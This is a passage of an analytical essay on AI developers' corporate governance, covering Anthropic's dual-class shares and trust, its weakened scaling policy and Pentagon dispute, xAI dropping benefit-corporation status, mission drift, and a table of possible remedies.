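When Anthropic listed, it added a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this single share. Investors who buy ordinary shares split the other 49.9% with the founders and other holders. These investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the registration statement, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

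The founders' power is much larger than their ownership. Each of the seven owns about 240 million shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together the founders own roughly a tenth. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce their interest in profit but not their votes.

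The founders vote their special share together. If most of them cannot agree, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so outside shareholders could not replace at once all the directors they elect. The trust's share has no expiry date.

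This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient investors better than the charters of most listed PBCs do, but it offers much less protection from the founders. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the same is true of relying on seven founders. Anthropic has also used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The trust still chooses its own appointees, but the founders have considerable influence over the rest of the board.

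### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this investor termination right a "kill switch" and noted in May 2026 that its full details were not public. loops found no such right in the company's charter that autumn. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, so loops concluded that the right must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

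The founders' special share has changed who could use such a right. If the right depends on general shareholder votes, outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders now have their own Class E shares, which Anthropic says carry votes only on "certain limited matters".

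On that reading, the threat to the mission's guardians now comes mainly from inside the company. The trust's directors oversee the work of the people who could overrule it, and most of those people own shares. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat the board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees could defeat the trust by voting with the founders. That might protect the company from reckless trustees, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff share a mistaken view.

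Investors did not seem troubled by their lack of control. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Their demand for the shares does not show that they valued the mission, since they may have expected the founders to pursue profit anyway, or wanted a stake in a fast-growing AI company on almost any terms.

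### Anthropic's weaker pause promise

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised that it would pause rather than train or release more powerful models without adequate safeguards. The promise mattered because it was specific and because keeping it could cost the company a great deal.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a weaker version. It would now consider delaying AI development mainly if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead.

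This argument is serious because the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and less careful companies took its place. Earlier versions of the policy also allowed some loosening if a rival went ahead without similar safeguards. But Anthropic made the original promise knowing that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is most valuable when a company is under pressure to continue. The change is therefore good evidence of drift in the company's commitments, though it does not show that Anthropic has released a model it would previously have held back.

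Later statements are consistent with the new policy. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the statement understates both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A registration statement is partly a sales document, so its tone is weaker evidence than the policy change.

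Anthropic is under financial pressure even though it has plenty of cash. Lévesque cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It has to keep growing very quickly to pay for that, which makes a long pause much more expensive.

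### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same week that Anthropic weakened its policy, it was resisting pressure from its most powerful customer, the US Defense Department, with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

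When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as the government. Its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Court rulings in the dispute have been mixed. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood.

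The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its mission ahead of money. It seems to have cost less than the company feared. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days, and a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. But Anthropic's leaders could not have known this would happen in February, when the government was threatening much of their business.

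Anthropic's structure does not explain the refusal very well. OpenAI, which is also a PBC with mission guardians, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, and it strengthened the wording after criticism. The directors of an ordinary company could also have refused, to protect its reputation and keep its staff.

The company's leaders are a better explanation of both decisions. Dario Amodei announced the refusal and had argued publicly for years that AI could help governments oppress their citizens. Kaplan defended the weaker scaling policy. There is no public evidence that the trust initiated or tried to block either decision, and in February its appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board. The structure may have helped by assuring the leaders that investors could not easily dismiss them, but it also left them free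 to drop a promise.

### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. It had no trust or foundation to oversee it, so the legal form was its only mission lock. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission.

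xAI made no public announcement, and the change went largely unnoticed for more than a year. It had been a benefit corporation for only about 14 months, long enough to owe at most one annual benefit report, and it does not seem to have published any. Musk and a small group of investors controlled the company, so they could change its legal form without the kind of public vote that Allbirds had to hold.

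Some of xAI's later conduct was poor by the standards of its industry. From 2024 it ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center, and residents and environmental groups blamed the turbines for polluting a poor neighborhood. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, though it published one the following month. In early 2026 several governments investigated the use of Grok to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

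These problems are not evidence that losing its benefit corporation status made xAI behave worse. xAI built its Memphis data center very quickly to catch up with its rivals, and it would have had the same reason to hurry had it remained a benefit corporation. Memphis residents could not have used that status to stop the turbines, because normally only shareholders can sue over the public benefit. The case does show how little the status restrained a founder who no longer wanted it.

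SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it went public in June. xAI is now part of an ordinary company that Musk controls.

### Do the guardians do too little or too much?

Lévesque asks whether legal structure affects what AI companies do. She compares the practices of Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and considers how OpenAI's structure changed over time. Google gives some idea of how a leading AI developer behaves without a mission lock. She concludes that despite their different structures, all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". She attributes this mainly to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces companies to keep raising money.

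Three companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from the effects of their other differences. Google can pay for AI research from its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside investors. If the three behave alike, structure may have no effect, or it may restrain OpenAI and Anthropic just enough to offset the greater financial pressure on them. Lévesque also overstates when she writes that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a clear counterexample, even if it later turned out to be good for business.

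Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem. They argue that OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company in 2023 and also set back their own cause, because Altman returned, most of the directors lost their seats and leading safety researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. OpenAI's guardians remain fully insulated from investors, so Fried and Reiter think something similar could happen again. They think Anthropic's termination right reduces that risk but makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little. They wrote before Anthropic gave its founders the special share, which makes it doubtful that outside investors could use the right without the founders' help.

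Their account of 2023 is persuasive about the danger to investors but less so about the harm to the mission. The researchers who left had several reasons, including the broken promise of computing power. Rival companies founded by people who care about safety could make the industry more careful or speed up the race. The directors may also have failed because they had too little power. They could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff or computing power OpenAI needed to survive without him.

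The two worries are compatible, because guardians who depend on a company's managers for information may do nothing for years, then act suddenly and badly when they lose confidence in those managers. OpenAI's old board behaved somewhat like this. Kolter and Christiano might do better if the safety committee regularly took part in decisions about new models instead of waiting for an emergency.

Fried and Reiter also point out that guardians at one or two companies may do society little good, because rivals without guardians will take the business those companies turn down. In the Pentagon dispute, the rival that took the business also had guardians.

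## How far does the older evidence apply to AI developers?

The older evidence is a good guide to how commercial pressure works on AI developers, but a poorer guide to how well any legal form will withstand it. Lenders, hospitals and browser makers faced similar pressures, but most of those pressures are stronger in AI and some mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the older record is probably too reassuring. However, AI researchers who care about safety have far more bargaining power than nurses or loan officers had, which may help protect the mission.

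### The need for capital

AI developers need far more money than any of the older hybrids did. HCA bought all six Mission Health hospitals for about $1.5 billion, whereas Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count. That is about a thousand times the $137 million that, according to The Elysian, OpenAI had raised before it created a for-profit arm in 2019. Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) accepts that an organization with a social purpose could reasonably decide that donations will never pay for work on this scale.

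Compartamos is the closest comparison to an AI developer, because its defenders also said its mission needed investors' money. Rosenberg doubted this because socially minded investors were available, but an AI developer needs far more money than such investors could supply. A microlender that grows slowly still helps its existing borrowers, whereas an AI developer that falls behind may lose its influence over how others build AI.

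Money also brings power that a charter cannot remove. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that anyone who controls the capital, computing power or knowledge a startup needs can sway its guardians, even if they hold all the formal votes. Even guardians who want exactly what the public wants may give way rather than let the company fail. Google had this kind of power over Mozilla without owning a share. Mozilla once replaced Google with Yahoo, but a leading AI developer may find its suppliers harder to replace. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

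Weiss also doubts that a cap on investors' profits does much good. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to new technology or to win customers for their own services, and a cap on the return from their shares does not limit those gains. A cap may even backfire, because investors with little to gain from future growth have less reason to give up money now for safety standards that might pay off later.

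### Employees who own shares

In the older cases, a stronger pursuit of profit often hurt workers. Hospitals that became for-profit, for example, cut jobs and pay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees of AI companies instead push their companies toward profit. It calls these employees, and suppliers such as Microsoft, "superstakeholders" because they own part of the company and also provide something it cannot do without. Employees on a salary usually prefer a stable company, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. AI researchers with shares gain a great deal if the gamble succeeds, and can easily find other work if it fails.

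An employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the November 2023 crisis, outside investors had considered valuing their stakes at zero. Employees who demanded Altman's return were therefore also protecting their own wealth.

The closest older parallel is the employee-owned consultancy EA Engineering, but its staff seldom have to choose between the mission and their savings. The evidence that owning shares turns staff against a mission therefore comes mainly from one week at one company, and the Harvard note describes its own account of that week as speculation. Employees can also defend a mission. Twelve former OpenAI employees told a court that removing nonprofit control would create pressure to "cut corners" on safety, but because they had already left, their brief is weak evidence of what current staff would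 do.

One idea in the note is to tie pay to safety, so that employees receive more shares if the company meets its safety goals, usually over three years. But some dangers may take much longer to appear, and a board that had itself drifted could choose easy goals. Research cited in the note found that executives almost always met the environmental and social targets their companies set. Another idea is to pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds, which the company would not have to repay if it kept to its mission. But an AI developer would have to sell a great many of these bonds, and few investors would buy them.

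### Competitors who take what a restrained company refuses

A nonprofit hospital that keeps an unprofitable emergency room open helps people nearby whatever other hospitals do, but the benefit of an AI developer holding back a dangerous model is much smaller if a rival releases a similar one a month later. Guardians would help more if most of the industry had them, but Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will choose to adopt them.

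Competition weakened missions in the older cases too, including at Mozilla and at nonprofit hospitals with for-profit rivals. How well those cases apply to AI depends on who is harmed. Bad medical advice from a chatbot mostly harms the chatbot's own users, and a careful developer can protect them much as a careful hospital protects its patients. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger depends on the least careful developer, and the older evidence is little help.

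Restraint by one company may still gain time, because few companies can build the most advanced models. It is unclear whether a company will accept losing ground to its rivals. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement, the company treats using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if that effort fails. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, asks in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether American developers will rethink their safeguards as they face more competition from less restrictive Chinese models.

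### A mission that is hard to audit

A lender can count its poor borrowers, and a hospital can count the patients it treats for free. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's mission offers no comparable benchmark for judging how directors balance it against profit. Suppose a new model could speed up medical research but also help criminals break into computer systems. Directors could defend either releasing it immediately or delaying it for a year as better for humanity.

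This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Average loan size misled some of Compartamos's critics, and North Carolina and HCA disagreed about what it meant to keep providing cancer care. Ben & Jerry's, with its very broad social mission, is the closest case, but its directors and owner argued about values. Disputes at an AI developer are often also about facts on which even experts may disagree, such as whether a model is dangerous.

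Weiss distinguishes between managers who ignore a danger because fixing it would cost money and managers who fail to notice it. Independent guardians are a sensible answer to the first problem, a conflict of interest, but they usually know less about the technology than the founders and may be worse at spotting a danger. Most of the older research concerns conflicts of interest, so it offers little guidance on choosing guardians who understand an AI system well enough to challenge the people who built it.

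A developer can make its mission easier to check by promising something specific. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, which was specific enough for journalists to report that the company had broken the promise. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News. Outsiders can check that pledge too, but it funds good works without restraining the business, as the money from Blue Cross of California's conversion did.

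### Governments that want the product

Governments also pressured older hybrids. Pennsylvania stopped Hershey's trustees from selling the company, and several American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities because of Ben & Jerry's decision on Israel. Unlike these states, the Pentagon demanded to use a company's product, Anthropic's AI models, in a way the company thought its mission forbade.

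Goldblatt thinks that a government can apply more pressure than any private company can resist, and that Anthropic held out because of its leader's conviction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* gives more weight to structure, which it says influences how boards approach decisions and how investors judge risk. One dispute involving two companies cannot settle the question, but Goldblatt's explanation fits the facts better because the company with the stronger formal safeguards was the one that reached an agreement.

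Official enforcement is also less dependable when the government wants the product. North Carolina's attorney general didn't need Mission's hospitals for anything, so he could concentrate on what the buyer had promised. A government that wants AI for surveillance or war would be a poor enforcer of a promise not to supply it. Andhra Pradesh had a milder conflict of interest, since it regulated microlenders while supporting a competing system of loans. Dividing power among several authorities may help. State attorneys general set the conditions on OpenAI, while a federal department put pressure on Anthropic.

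### Harm that nobody can undo

Some of the most encouraging older evidence is about recovery from mistakes. In Picone and colleagues' main analysis, death rates at converted hospitals eventually came back down, and Denmark passed a law to stop its foundations from hoarding money. The hospitals' recovery came too late for the patients who had died, but the hospitals could still improve. A late correction would be worth much less if an AI model had already helped someone start an epidemic, or if people had lost control of the model.

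A mission lock reliable enough for a hospital could be far too unreliable for an AI developer. Suppose a lock stops 95% of harmful decisions, and an organization faces 20 of them. On average, one gets through. A hospital could probably repair the damage. But if each of an AI developer's 20 decisions could cause a permanent catastrophe, the lock has to stop them all. The chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming that the failures are independent.

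This is the best reason not to take comfort from studies in which most organizations kept to their mission, but it does not apply to every harm from AI. The Harvard note points out that biased results and copyright breaches come to light fairly quickly and that companies can correct them. On catastrophic risks, the note quotes law professor Roberto Tallarita, who compares AI with nuclear weapons and biological hazards, which the law does not leave to ordinary controls.

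### The case that structure will be overwhelmed

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. A bidder who plans to make a clean company more profitable by polluting might offer a high price for it. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

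The Harvard note extends the idea to pressure from employees and suppliers. It concludes that drift may be inevitable, and that people who take the dangers of AI seriously should not rely on companies' private arrangements to address them. Both companies were privately held when the note appeared. Anthropic has since gone public, so outside shareholders matter more, although the founders' votes protect it from a hostile takeover.

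In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) argue more broadly that nonprofits are better at keeping to a mission and ordinary companies are better at raising money, but hybrids have the weaknesses of both. Their summary of the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), says that OpenAI's nonprofit lacks a traditional charity's independent board and enforceable limits, while the company escapes the threat of takeover and a clear duty to investors. Directors who represent the public have formal authority but no money or staff of their own, and Levine-Schnur and Ofir think this explains why Altman returned within days of being fired.

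Levine-Schnur and Ofir also quote a November 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that he could not say he and his colleagues were committed to the nonprofit. If they became a "b-corp" three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". Levine-Schnur and Ofir conclude that OpenAI either betrayed a real commitment or had used the nonprofit as a facade from the start. The entry is evidence that a co-founder had doubts, but a third explanation is possible. People can mean a promise when they make it and gradually give it up as it becomes harder to keep, which is how mission drift usually happens.

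The general claim about hybrids is too strong. Compartamos took on private investors and still lent to millions of poor women, and Novo Nordisk has outside investors but its foundation still controls it. But their missions conflicted less with profit than OpenAI's does, so these cases do not refute what Levine-Schnur and Ofir say about OpenAI.

### The case for keeping guardians

Guardians can be useful without winning every dispute. If they delay a release by a month or obtain one more safety test, they may reduce the danger even at a company that mostly pursues profit. The older cases modestly support this. Mozilla kept powerful ad blockers working although the blockers threatened its largest customer's income, and Ben and Jerry's directors say they saved a plant in Vermont. A Lawfare article describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's custom structures as more promising than the ordinary benefit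 corporation.

Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to remove its guardians for acting on a real threat to humanity, partly because they would fear public criticism. But this restraint depends on investors believing in the threat before it is obvious. Anthropic's trustees may also choose not to act. The trust's purposes include shareholders' financial interests, so its trustees never have to put the mission first.

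Goldblatt argues that even when a company's structure cannot stop it from drifting from its mission, the structure can make the drift visible and difficult. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to approve its restructuring, which gave critics months to object. xAI had no such overseers, and most people didn't notice when it dropped its benefit corporation status.

A mission may also benefit a company commercially. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) argues that a shared purpose can motivate employees and partly replace supervision by shareholders. There is some evidence that a mission also attracts investors, since venture capital firms with impact funds were more likely to back PBCs. Weiss worries that unusual structures will instead drive away money and talent. Anthropic's $141 billion suggests that this isn't a serious problem for a leading developer, though it could be for a small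 startup. However, staff and customers reward good conduct they can see, so they give a company little reason to pay for precautions that nobody outside would notice.

Minnesota's stricter reporting rules suggest that weak enforcement is often a choice. OpenAI's case also shows that officials can strengthen a company's promise to serve its mission. The open letter Not For Private Gain objected that directors of the proposed public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the charitable mission. The attorneys general later required the directors to consider only the mission in questions of safety and security. But Fried and Reiter warn that the attorneys general may lack the will, resources or political influence to enforce such terms.

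### Which remedies have support

The older cases support specific duties enforced by an outsider who can impose a serious penalty, but it matters who that outsider is. Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company and some large, long-term stockholders sue the trustees. The Harvard note points out that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the business, but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something dangerous and profitable. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors who wanted to enforce the owner's promises mostly had no right to sue.

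Payments to charity are a weaker remedy because they would compensate the public for a lost asset without making the company's products safer. The campaign group Public Citizen argued that OpenAI should pay independent charities at least $30 billion for giving up nonprofit control, citing the Blue Cross of California conversion.

Levine-Schnur and Ofir want governments either to make nonprofit limits binding or, accepting that ordinary companies will dominate AI, to regulate those companies through competition law, disclosure rules and safety requirements. They also recommend public projects such as Apertus, an open language model built by Swiss public institutions. Although Apertus does not answer to investors, it cannot restrain investor-backed companies.

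Regulating every developer is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses the problem of less careful rivals. The ratings reflect how well the older evidence supports each remedy, without adjusting for differences between AI and the older cases.

| Remedy | Older case in its favor | Strength of support | Main doubt about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Ben and Jerry's board, which says it prevented a plant closure | Weak: the account is the directors' own, and they later lost their seats | Guardians rely on managers for information |
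| Published mission measures | A government website on hospital quality, which may have discouraged new owners from cutting too far | Weak to moderate: other things changed over the same period | No agreed measure of benefit to humanity |
| Outside audit | Detroit Medical Center, where an auditor could check promises on spending and closures | Weak: Mission Health's monitor generally found compliance while patients complained about care | Auditors need access and a clear standard |
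| Enforceable conditions | Denmark's payout rule for foundations, and state laws that reduced hospital conversions | Moderate to strong for specific duties, weak for vague ones | "Safety" is hard to define, and officials may not act in time |
| Regulation of all firms alike | The federal threat to stop Medicare payments at Mission Health, under rules that cover hospitals of every kind | Moderate: HCA responded within weeks, but the Andhra Pradesh order hurt poor people elsewhere | Foreign rivals may escape the rules, and governments are also customers |
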